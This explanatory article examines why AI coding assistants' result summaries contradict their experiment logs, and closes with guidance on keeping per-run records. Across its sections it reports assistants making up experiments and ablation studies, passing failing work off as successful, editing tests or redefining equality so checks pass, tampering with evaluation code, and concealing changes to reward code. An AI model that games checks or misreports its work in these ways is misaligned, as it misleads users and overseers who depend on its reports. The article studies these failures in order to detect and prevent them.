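# When AI-written result summaries do not match the experiment logs

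## What an AI-written result summary is and what can be wrong with it

An AI coding assistant, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that can write software, run it and act on the output. People also use these assistants to run experiments, for instance to test whether a change to a machine-learning model makes it more accurate. The assistant then writes a *result summary*, which describes what it did and what it found. The summary may be a two-line chat message or a full scientific paper, and it is often the only account of the experiment that anyone reads.

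The summary does not always agree with the files the experiment leaves behind. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding assistants with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The reports came from software development in public code repositories, so the share may well differ for research experiments.

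### From request to summary

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. A program called the *harness* combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command in the terminal. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request. The cycle stops when the model writes a message instead of requesting another command, and that message is the summary.

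The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares the message with the files on disk. The assistant may run its own checks, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verification as one of three phases of the work, but the model decides which checks a task needs.

The model also reads less than the experiment printed. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which is for developers who build their own harness, recommends limiting each command's output to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text). The harness keeps the beginning and end of longer output and cuts the middle. At the guide's rate of four bytes per token, the limit is about 40,000 characters. A training program that prints a 100-character line for each of 5,000 steps produces 500,000 characters, so the model would get roughly the first 200 lines and the last 200, with a note that text is missing between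 them. It would not see a warning at step 2,500 that half the data failed to load. If the program saved a log, the assistant could still find the warning, but only if it opened the log and searched it. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation also warns that large outputs may be truncated.

The assistant loses more information during long jobs, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a job of several hours can overflow it. Codex then replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. Claude Code does the same, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second copy of the assistant with its own context window, which returns only a summary when it finishes. By the end of a long job, the assistant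 may therefore have only summaries of the experiments it is reporting on.

An AI agent may be instructed to keep its summaries short. The instructions that OpenAI suggests for Codex ask for very concise messages and, when the user wants to see a command's output, for the important details or key lines. This is convenient for a user who can open the files. Many readers don't have the files or never look at them. They hand over a task, do something else and come back to a finished report.

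### Runs, records and numerical claims

Suppose a user has a program that classifies photographs and wants to know whether removing blurry ones from the data it learns from makes it more accurate. The assistant trains one version of the program without the blurry photographs and another on all of them. The version trained on all the photographs is the *baseline*, which the other version is compared with.

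A *run* is one execution of the experiment with fixed settings. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs, which the program generates from a starting number called the *seed*. Changing the seed changes the result a little even when everything else stays the same, so the assistant runs each version with three seeds, making six runs.

Every run uses three separate sets of photographs. The classifier learns from the *training data*. The assistant uses the *validation data* to make choices, such as when to stop training. It uses the *test data* only at the end, so accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on new photographs. Validation accuracy tends to be higher because the assistant picked the settings that did well on those photographs.

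| Training data | Seed | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 0.858 | 0.842 |
| Filtered | 2 | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| Filtered | 3 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| All (baseline) | 1 | 0.849 | 0.833 |
| All (baseline) | 2 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| All (baseline) | 3 | 0.847 | 0.830 |

Suppose the program saved these values, along with the mean test accuracies of 0.843 for the filtered data and 0.834 for the baseline. The *run records* are the files where it saved them, together with its logs and saved settings. The assistant's own prose is not a run record, even if it is in the same folder in a file called "results", because a number in the assistant's notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

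The *transcript* is a separate, step-by-step record of the assistant's messages, its commands and their outputs. Claude Code, for example, saves one for each session as a plain-text file on the user's computer. A reader needs the transcript because an experiment that never ran leaves no log to contradict the summary. The transcript can show that the assistant never issued a command that could have started the experiment. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to look for assistants that say tests passed without having run any.

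A *numerical claim* is a reported figure together with what it is said to measure, such as "mean test accuracy of 84.3% over three seeds, with filtering". The description is needed because "84.3%" alone cannot be right or wrong. Settings that the assistant chose, such as the number of training steps, do not count as numerical claims here because they are not results.

### Three kinds of fault

The simplest error is a number that the records do not support. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, an assistant added four files to a list of pending tasks and reported that the number of tasks had gone from 6 to 14, but the folder contained 10.

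Some summaries also claim that failed work succeeded. Another assistant in the same collection sent a fix to a running service and reported the service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to an older version of the code, which was still running, and the new version had not started.

Such a claim can also be about something the assistant never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding assistants build other assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), on a system that extends existing machine-learning papers, describes drafts that included whole experiments the system never ran, although its instructions explicitly forbade this. These experiments often appeared in side analyses,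 where a reviewer is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

The remaining fault is a favourable reading of an unclear output. An assistant ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the assistant announced "All clean." But Biome can print that line alongside error messages, so it was good evidence only that a check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

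A summary of the photograph experiment could make the same mistake. The filtered mean is 0.9 percentage points higher, but the weakest filtered run (83.6%) is below the best baseline run (83.9%). "Filtering clearly improves accuracy" would overstate the evidence from three seeds, even though every figure behind it is correct.

All of these are *unfaithful claims*, which are statements about the assistant's own work that the records contradict or that go beyond what the records establish. A claim that goes beyond the records may still be true. The term applies whether or not the assistant had anything like an intention to mislead.

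### Why "not in the log" does not mean "invented"

For numbers it is possible to be more exact. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers written by AI research agents and sorted their numerical claims by what the files contained. A claim is *traceable* if the run records give that value for the quantity described, allowing for rounding. It has a *wrong source* (it is misattributed) if the value is in the records but belongs to another experiment, metric, model or run. It is *not found* if nothing in the available records supports the value. Applied to the photograph experiment, the definitions work like this:

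| Claim in the summary | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With filtering, mean test accuracy was 84.3% | 0.843, saved as that mean | Traceable |
| With filtering, mean test accuracy was 85.1% | 0.851, the test accuracy for seed 2 alone | Wrong source |
| With filtering, test accuracy reached 87.1% | 0.871, a validation accuracy | Wrong source |
| The filter removed 6.2% of the photographs | No such value | Not found |

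Real cases are similar. In one paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked, an agent reported a fidelity (a measure of how close a quantum state is to its target) of 0.9992 for its proposed method. In the files, that value was the baseline's result.

A reader may suspect that the assistant made up the 6.2% in the last row, and it may have. It may instead have counted the photographs before and after filtering and calculated the percentage while writing, without saving the counts or the result. The program may have printed the percentage to the screen without writing it to a file. Or the assistant may have taken the figure from a published paper on blurry photographs without citing the paper, in which case the figure was never a result of this experiment.

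The reader may also simply have opened the wrong log. Six runs leave at least six sets of records, and a number missing from one may be in another. Once the reader finds it there, the claim is traceable if the summary cites that other run, but it has a wrong source if the summary cites the run whose log the reader opened first.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "not found" only for absence from the available files and do not treat it as a finding of fabrication. This seems right, because a reader cannot tell from the files alone whether a number was never calculated or was calculated but not saved, though the transcript sometimes makes this clear. A reader who finds no source for a number has good reason to ask the assistant for the calculation or to repeat the run, but not yet to accuse it of anything.

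### Faithful reporting and good work

A summary's faithfulness is separate from the quality of the experiment it describes. If filtering had lowered the accuracy and the assistant had said so, the summary would have been faithful even though the result was disappointing. In contrast, the assistant that miscounted the pending tasks had created and saved all four new files correctly, and only the total in its summary was wrong.

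One case collected by Yang and colleagues illustrates both halves of the distinction. An assistant rebuilt a plugin for the program OpenCode and tested whether it would start, using a stand-in for OpenCode. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The assistant assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues offer a faithful alternative, which reports the 19-millisecond test, names the stand-in, and adds that startup in the real program remains unchecked. The plugin would still have been broken, but the user would have known what to try next.

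*AgentSWE* does not count a report as unsupported merely because the delivered program later fails a hidden test. If the assistant wrote that the program passed its development tests, and it did, the report is still supported.

A number that can be traced to the records may still come from a flawed experiment. Suppose that some of the test photographs had slipped into the training data. The classifier would partly be recognizing pictures it had already learned from, so 84.3% would overstate its accuracy on new ones, even though the figure matched the records exactly. Comparing a summary with the records can show that the assistant described the experiment correctly, but judging the experiment itself requires examining its design.

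### What rests on the figure

In the photograph example, the user decides whether to adopt the filter based on one comparison. The true difference in mean test accuracy is 0.9 percentage points. If the assistant reports seed 2's result instead of the filtered mean, the difference becomes 1.7 points, nearly double. If it compares the validation figure of 87.1% with the baseline's test mean of 83.4%, the difference becomes 3.7 points, about four times the real one. A user might be willing to discard photographs for a gain of 3.7 points but not for 0.9. Someone who believes in the larger gain will also probably spend the following week on stricter filters instead of on something more promising.

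Larger decisions can rest on the same kind of figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give the examples of funding a line of research, adopting a method and publishing a result. They point out that readers can question a human analyst about a report, whereas readers of an agent's report often never see the code or logs behind it. Errors can also persist after the session that produced them. Another assistant may resume the job from the written summary and use it to choose the next run without retracing the earlier steps, so a wrong claim that the first reader misses may never be checked again.

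Some errors do less damage than this, such as a miscounted task list, which is a nuisance. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an assistant told a user that its repair was already part of a particular pull request, a bundle of changes that developers review before adding it to the main code. The developers had merged it into the main code more than an hour before the repair existed, so anyone who believed the assistant would have wrongly thought that the main code contained the repair.

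## Why assistants report results that the records do not support

Researchers have proposed four main causes. The assistant may no longer have the record when it writes the summary. Someone may have asked it for a result that does not exist. Its training may have made it inclined to please the reader (sycophancy), or to score well on a test without doing the task (reward hacking). Researchers have run experiments on all four, but most measured related problems, such as failed tasks or edited tests, rather than false result summaries.

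### Losing the record

A language model writes prose one token at a time, choosing each token based on what is probable given everything in the context window, rather than copying and pasting. If the window contains "mean test accuracy 0.843", "84.3%" will usually be the most probable way to finish a sentence reporting that result. But in the photograph experiment, the window also contains 0.842, 0.851 and 0.858 next to very similar words, and any of them could end up in the summary. If the right number has dropped out of the window, the model can still finish the sentence with a number that looks reasonable.

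*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured how well models reproduce lists of numbers exactly. On average, the models reproduced 63.5% of the numbers in lists of 100, 15.7% in lists of 300, and 7.1% in lists of 500. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for result summaries, which might contain twenty numbers, since several models were nearly perfect at 100. At 500, some models produced none of the expected numbers in more than half of their runs, which looks more like a failure to write out the list than like misread digits. *Jr. AI Scientist* reports far fewer transcription errors in actual papers after a program turned some of the results into finished tables, so that the writing agent did not have to retype them, but it gives no count.

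Compaction has received more study. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from 200 tasks that an assistant had solved in all three attempts. Partway through a successful attempt, they replaced the history with notes about a tenth as long, written by one of twelve models. The assistant then continued from the notes, with as many further actions as the original attempt had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with notes from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

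Some of this loss may have nothing to do with the notes, since an assistant that solves a task three times can still fail the fourth time, and the limit on actions left no room for a slower route. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. On web searches, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a coding assistant's progress is stored in files it can reread, whereas search findings exist mostly in the conversation. When they removed the notes entirely at the three-quarter point, the assistant still finished 71.9% of the coding tasks from the half-finished files alone, compared with 15.6% when it had to start again from the original files. If the same holds for experiments, a number the program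 saved should survive compaction better than one it only printed to the screen.

Notes can also change the meaning of what they condense. *Slipstream* (2026) reports real cases of notes containing information that the original conversation did not support. Chen and colleagues found that notes often presented an unresolved guess as settled. This happened in 56.7% of failures where the assistant stopped too early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions. In the photograph experiment, "filtering is ahead so far, two seeds still to run" might become "filtering improves accuracy". Such an error can last because, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each compaction in Codex, Claude Code and several similar programs starts from the notes that the previous one left.

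None of this directly measures errors in result summaries. CompAct-Bench counts finished tasks, and a failure could have several causes. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied whether agents lose track of what they have completed, but it could not fully separate the effects of missing information, misstated progress, and poor use of information that was in the notes. It is reasonable to infer that compaction makes summaries less accurate, but the size of the effect is unknown.

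Subagents create a similar problem, because the main assistant often sees only their conclusions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case in which a lead agent accepted website quotations from another agent without opening any of the sites, then wrote in its conclusion, "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

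Sometimes agents have the record but fail to use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An LLM did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures, the study cannot show how often such systems catch their mistakes. But the findings suggest that a longer memory would not prevent all of these failures.

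Using a plain text search that did not depend on the LLM's judgment, Wang and colleagues also found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so the model's motives cannot explain the answer.

### Being asked for a result that does not exist

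The clearest examples of made-up results come from the development of *Jr. AI Scientist*, a system described in November 2025 that drafts a paper, gets comments from AI reviewers and revises the draft. When the reviewers commented that a paper had too few *ablation studies*, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score rose. Ablation studies are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to measure its contribution. A human author would be expected to run the missing experiments or admit that they were missing.

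The developers first told the agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for an experiment it could not do, but it still tended to invent them. They then gave it the real results in an organized form, with a description of each setting and what happened. This helped more but did not end the problem.

These observations come from building a system, not from a controlled experiment. The developers do not say how many drafts contained invented studies or how much each remedy reduced that number, and the system used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Still, the order in which the remedies worked suggests that the missing record and the request for a result together lead the agent to invent studies. An agent with real ablation results can satisfy the reviewer without making anything up. Without them, it must either fail to satisfy the reviewer or invent something.

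The reviewers could not notice this because they read the paper without the result files. For one of the three baseline papers, the developers chose a generated paper that the reviewers had scored 6 over others scored 6.25 and 6.5, because they found more made-up numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the user in the photograph example had written, "I'm fairly sure the blurry photographs are hurting us." A sycophantic assistant might report the gain of 0.9 percentage points and leave out that the weakest filtered run did worse than the best baseline run.

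One likely cause is a common training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. This rewards accuracy only to the extent that people notice it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and that models trained to predict their preferences sometimes scored such answers higher too.

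In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, people approved more answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the wrong programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. These conditions are fairly close to those of a user who has a few minutes to check an assistant's report, although the models are now old and the participants judged answers rather than summaries of experiments.

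The problem has also appeared in a released model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become noticeably more flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Smyth and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2026) for evidence that reinforcement learning can make models increasingly sensitive to what they believe graders reward, and that they sometimes favour a completed task over honesty.

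How much sycophancy explains depends on how broadly one defines it. Smyth and colleagues use the word for echoing a view the user has expressed. By that definition, it cannot explain their results, because their prompts expressed no view and the assistants still claimed to have read files they had not opened. By the broader definition used here, it might, since almost anyone who hands over a task would like to hear that it is finished. But the broader definition is harder to test, because nearly every favourable error would count as something the user wanted to hear.

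### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing the intended task. An assistant that must make a failing test pass might edit the test instead of repairing the program.

To count such cases, researchers need to tell cheating from a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The assistants were told to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so any assistant that passed must have cheated.

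On repairs to real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks where one expected value in the tests was wrong and in 54% of tasks where two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated in only 2.9%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing programs that detected the test and returned a special answer, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

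Small changes to the set-up made a large difference, as these results for tasks with contradictory tests show:

| Tasks | Model | Change | Cheating rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | Strict instructions to stop and explain a faulty test | 92% to 1% |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | Stricter instructions | 66% to 54% |
| Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | Stricter instructions | 55% to 50% |
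| Software projects | GPT-5 | An option to stop and ask for a human | 54% to 9% |
| Software projects | o3 | An option to stop and ask for a human | 49% to 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting assistants try again after a failure raised cheating on the software projects from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models.

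These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most tasks can be solved without cheating. They also do not measure false reporting, since an assistant that edits a test and tells the user so has written a faithful summary. A reader can still be misled, because after a successful hack the log shows that all the tests passed. The summary can then match the log because the assistant has made the log itself unreliable.

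Machine-learning experiments offer similar opportunities. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found that agents tampered with the evaluation code or used data set aside for testing when they had the chance. In the photograph experiment, either action could raise the saved accuracy without improving the classifier. The behaviour has continued in newer models. Smyth and colleagues describe the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the test they were taking.

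An early experiment linked this kind of cheating to sycophancy. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in progressively worse ways. In an early task, it could score well by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished, which is very close to a false result summary. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had not trained it to change. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about one in 700, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never changed the code in 100,000 attempts. This suggests that learning to please users can make other kinds of cheating slightly more likely.

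Anthropic followed this up with more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making the test program exit early with a signal that means success. It also began to misbehave where cheating brought no reward. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of attempts. This wider misbehavior fell greatly when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which suggests that it came partly from learning to do something the model had reason to treat as forbidden. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the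 knowledge of how to cheat, the study shows that training can have these effects but doesn't establish that it has had them in the assistants people use.

### The argument for a common cause

Sycophancy, edited tests and false summaries may all have the same cause. The argument is that graders can see an assistant's report more easily than its work and give favourable reports better scores, so training produces assistants that write favourable reports.

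The first premise is true in some settings. The AI reviewers in Jr. AI Scientist were given only the paper, and a person comparing two answers is unlikely to open the log files. But much of the training for coding assistants uses automatic tests, which do not grade the report. Some automatic graders also inspect files and transcripts. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the report affects the grade in a company's training.

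There is better evidence for the second premise. The invented ablation studies raised a review score although the experiments had not changed. Yang and colleagues cite work by Advani (2026) showing that LLM judges can rely on confident closing language when they decide whether a task is complete. They also mention SALMON, a system whose assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect. But confidence alone does not always work, so a favourable report probably has to be believable as well. In another study they cite, Zheng and colleagues gave a GPT-4 judge the same persuasive text in reply to every question, without any information about the task, and the text won less than 1% of comparisons.

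The closest direct evidence for the third premise comes from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the outputs an agent would receive from its tools. Yang and colleagues report that it learned during training to add assurances of success to those outputs, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. The experiment by Wen and colleagues provides similar evidence for answers to questions. For coding assistants' reports, however, the premise is still a conjecture. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that current rewards favour completion over faithful reporting, and they propose testing this by training assistants with feedback on individual claims.

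They also suggest testing a grader with three reports on the same task records: one faithful, one overstated, and one so cautious that it leaves out real achievements. The work should get the same grade in all three cases. If it gets a higher grade with the overstated report, the second premise holds for that grader.

### Careless record-keeping as a rival explanation

Assistants may simply be careless. They may run many experiments, lose track of which number came from which experiment, and report the wrong one. This explanation does not assume that assistants are rewarded for favourable reports.

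Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide the strongest support for this. Most of the unsupported numbers they checked were real values from the wrong source, as one would expect from an author with untidy notes. They also reanalysed 540 judgments of work by AI research agents. The agents' papers often failed to match the code or contained numbers that could not be traced, but they almost never failed the criteria for open cheating, such as hard-coded values or the use of test data in training. Some errors also have no obvious benefit to the assistant, such as the count of 14 pending tasks instead of 10.

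Careless errors should sometimes make the results look worse, whereas errors that come from rewarding good news should mostly make them look better. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. This seems to favour the reward explanation, but the sample includes only claims that a user had challenged and the assistant had then admitted were wrong. Users are much more likely to notice a repair that doesn't work than a success that the assistant forgot to mention.

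Careless errors in numbers do not always split evenly between too favourable and too unfavourable, so counting how many wrong numbers are too favourable is not a fair test of whether carelessness explains them. Suppose the assistant in the photograph experiment means to report the filtered mean of 84.3% but copies the test accuracy of a single seed by mistake. Two of the three test accuracies (84.2% and 83.6%) are below the mean, so this error would usually make filtering look worse. If it copies a validation accuracy instead, the error would always make filtering look better, because all three validation accuracies are above the mean. A fair test would compare the assistant's errors with those that random mix-ups would produce from the same files.

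Carelessness also does not explain why a writing agent invented a complete ablation study after being told not to. And it does not explain why GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the contradictory software tasks but only 9% when it could stop and ask for help, since that option did not improve its record-keeping.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Carelessness can account for many wrong numbers, and a reward for good news could affect which of them the assistant checks. An assistant may look for a mistake after a disappointing result but go straight to writing the summary after an impressive one. Human researchers do this too. But this combined explanation is a conjecture, and the studies described here do not test it.

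### Whether "lying" is the right word

Lying usually means saying something one believes is false in order to deceive someone. A false summary does not show what the assistant believed, or whether "believe" is the right word for a language model. Smyth and colleagues therefore leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming and ask only whether evidence in the assistant's context contradicts its final response.

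The transcript can narrow the possible explanations for an unsupported claim. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* gives the example of an agent that wrongly claims another agent never provided some information. An outside observer cannot tell this mistake from deliberate deception without the logs, which at least make it possible to check whether the information arrived.

Suppose the assistant wrote "all six runs finished" in the photograph summary when one had crashed. If compaction removed the crash message before the assistant wrote the summary, "lying" is the wrong word. If the message was still in the context window but the assistant never referred to it, the assistant may have overlooked it, much as the agents studied by Wang and colleagues ignored evidence available to them. The case for "lying" is strongest if the assistant wrote "run 5 crashed, but I'll report six" in its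 working notes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a study with roughly this kind of case, in which agents submitted only their best results, barely disclosed this if at all, and showed in their transcripts that they were aware of it.

Even such notes are not conclusive. Earlier research, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite, found that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer. So an innocent explanation in the notes might be incomplete, and an incriminating one might not give the real cause.

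Someone who only has to decide whether to trust a number usually doesn't need to know whether the assistant misreported it intentionally, because the number is wrong either way. Intent matters more for deciding what to fix. Better records would help an assistant that lost the crash message, but they would do much less for one that read the message and left it out.

### Training assistants to report honestly

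If a single grade covers both the work and the report, an assistant may lose points for admitting a failure. One remedy is to grade the two separately, which OpenAI tried in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, it is asked to write a *confession* that lists the instructions it had to follow and says whether it complied with them. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

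The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, including reward hacking. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in more than a fifth of those. The model already confessed often before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

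The method does not make the original answer more honest. A user who reads only the summary may still see "all tests pass", because the assistant admits to editing a test only in a separate text. A confession can include only what the model can recognize. If the assistant copied 85.1% from the wrong run and nothing in its context window reveals the mistake, it could confess honestly and still not mention it.

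Developers could also train the assistant on the summary itself, by checking each claim against the records and rewarding the assistant for claims the records support. Yang and colleagues recommend telling the assistant which claim was wrong and which record shows this, so it can correct the error without withdrawing the rest of the report. They warn that an assistant could otherwise learn to say very little, since a report with no claims has no false ones. It could also learn to write false claims that the checker misses, much as Qwen-AgentWorld learned to score well with its judge. They leave it to future experiments to test whether such training can make reports more faithful without making the work worse.

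## Recording results so that a summary can be checked

A person or program can check a claim only against records that exist. A user can ask for good records before the first experiment starts, and the assistant can write most of the code that produces them. The preparations below are listed in the order a user would set them up.

### One record for every run

The program that runs the experiment should write one record per run, containing an identifier, the code version, the settings, the seed, the data split (training, validation or test), the metric's name and value, and whether the run finished. If the assistant types these values into a file instead, they can contain the same copying errors as its summary.

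JSON is a common text format in which each value follows a name, called its *key*. A JSON record for the filtered run with seed 2 might look like this:

```
{
  "run_id": "filtered_seed2",
  "status": "finished",
  "code_version": "4e1a9c7",
  "blurry_photos_removed": true,
  "training_steps": 5000,
  "seed": 2,
  "validation_accuracy": 0.871,
  "test_accuracy": 0.851
}
```

The last two keys name both the data split and the metric. This is the same record with vague keys:

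```
{
  "id": "run5_new",
  "ok": 1,
  "version": "latest",
  "flag": true,
  "n": 5000,
  "s": 2,
  "acc1": 0.871,
  "acc2": 0.851
}
```

The numbers are identical, but a reader now has to guess whether `acc2` is the test accuracy, whether `n` counts training steps or photographs, and which code was the "latest" on the day of the run. An assistant that returns to the file after compaction has to guess too, and if it guesses wrong, it will attribute a number to the wrong source.

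A good key does not prevent every mistake. In one paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked, an agent reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but the value was a standard deviation, which measures spread, from a key called `rel_l2_std` in a different run. The key at least let a reader discover the mistake. Descriptive keys also help automatic checkers, which can compare the words in a key with the words in a claim.

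Most projects can record the code version with Git, which stores successive versions of code and gives each one an identifier. If the assistant edits the code and runs it without saving a new version, the identifier will point to the wrong code, so the experiment program should either not start or record that there are unsaved changes. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, also recommend recording a hash of the data, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. In the photograph experiment, the hashes would show that the data changed between seed 1 and seed 2, when the assistant loosened the blur filter, even if both runs were labeled "filtered".

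The settings and seeds matter because agents often make small errors when describing their experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the verdicts of an LLM judge. The judge found that one paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, and that another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

Crashed runs need records as well. If the third filtered run had crashed without leaving a record, the mean would be 84.65% instead of 84.3%, and nothing in the folder would show that a run was missing. A program that runs out of memory may stop before it can write anything, so the script that launches it should create the record before training begins, with the status "started", and change the status to "finished" at the end. Once the job is over, any record still marked "started" belongs to a run that failed.

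*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a simpler rule, in which the system runs the agent's script itself and counts the code as working only if a result file appears. This catches early crashes, but a run could still write a file and then fail. The system also tells the agent to put later improvements in a new script, so they do not overwrite the first results. Giving every repeated run a new identifier also prevents overwriting.

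These records take up almost no space. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases already save runs, settings and metrics. The main difficulty is keeping names consistent. If the assistant renames `test_accuracy` to `accuracy_test` halfway through the experiment, a script that looks for the old name may skip the later runs without warning.

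### Calculations by script

In the photograph experiment, the program saved the two mean test accuracies but not the difference between them or the share of photographs that the filter removed. If the assistant calculates these values while writing, nobody can trace them to a file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found such values when they read 14 claims by Claude Opus 5.5 that their automatic checker could not confirm.

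A short script can read the run records, calculate the derived values and save them to a second file. It would save the percentage of photographs removed (6.2%) along with the number before and after filtering (say, 50,000 and 46,900).

The keys in this file should show how each figure was calculated, because one result can produce several different figures. Filtering raised mean test accuracy from 83.4% to 84.3%. That is a gain of 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 1.1%, or a 5.4% reduction in mistakes. All three are correct, but an assistant that calculates as it writes can choose whichever looks best, and many readers would misunderstand "a 5.4% improvement". A key such as `test_accuracy_gain_percentage_points` makes both problems less likely.

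The script should also save the identifiers of the runs it used, so that a reader can check whether it included the wrong ones. For example, if the folder contains a short trial run called `filtered_trial`, a script that averages every run whose name begins with "filtered" would include it and save a wrong mean under the correct key.

The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which values the summary will need. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called data-to-paper that avoids this problem. To include a derived value, the model writes a formula in the text, using values from the output files, and adds a short explanation. A program does the arithmetic and prints the formula in an appendix. The model can still choose an unsuitable formula, but the reader can see which one it chose.

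### Figures that a program inserts

Even when every value is in a file, the assistant can copy the wrong one into its summary. It can avoid retyping numbers by writing sentences with named gaps, which a program then fills from the results file. The assistant would write:

```
With filtering, mean test accuracy was {filtered_mean_test_accuracy},
compared with {baseline_mean_test_accuracy} without it.
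```

After filling, the sentence would be:

```
With filtering, mean test accuracy was 84.3%,
compared with 83.4% without it.
```

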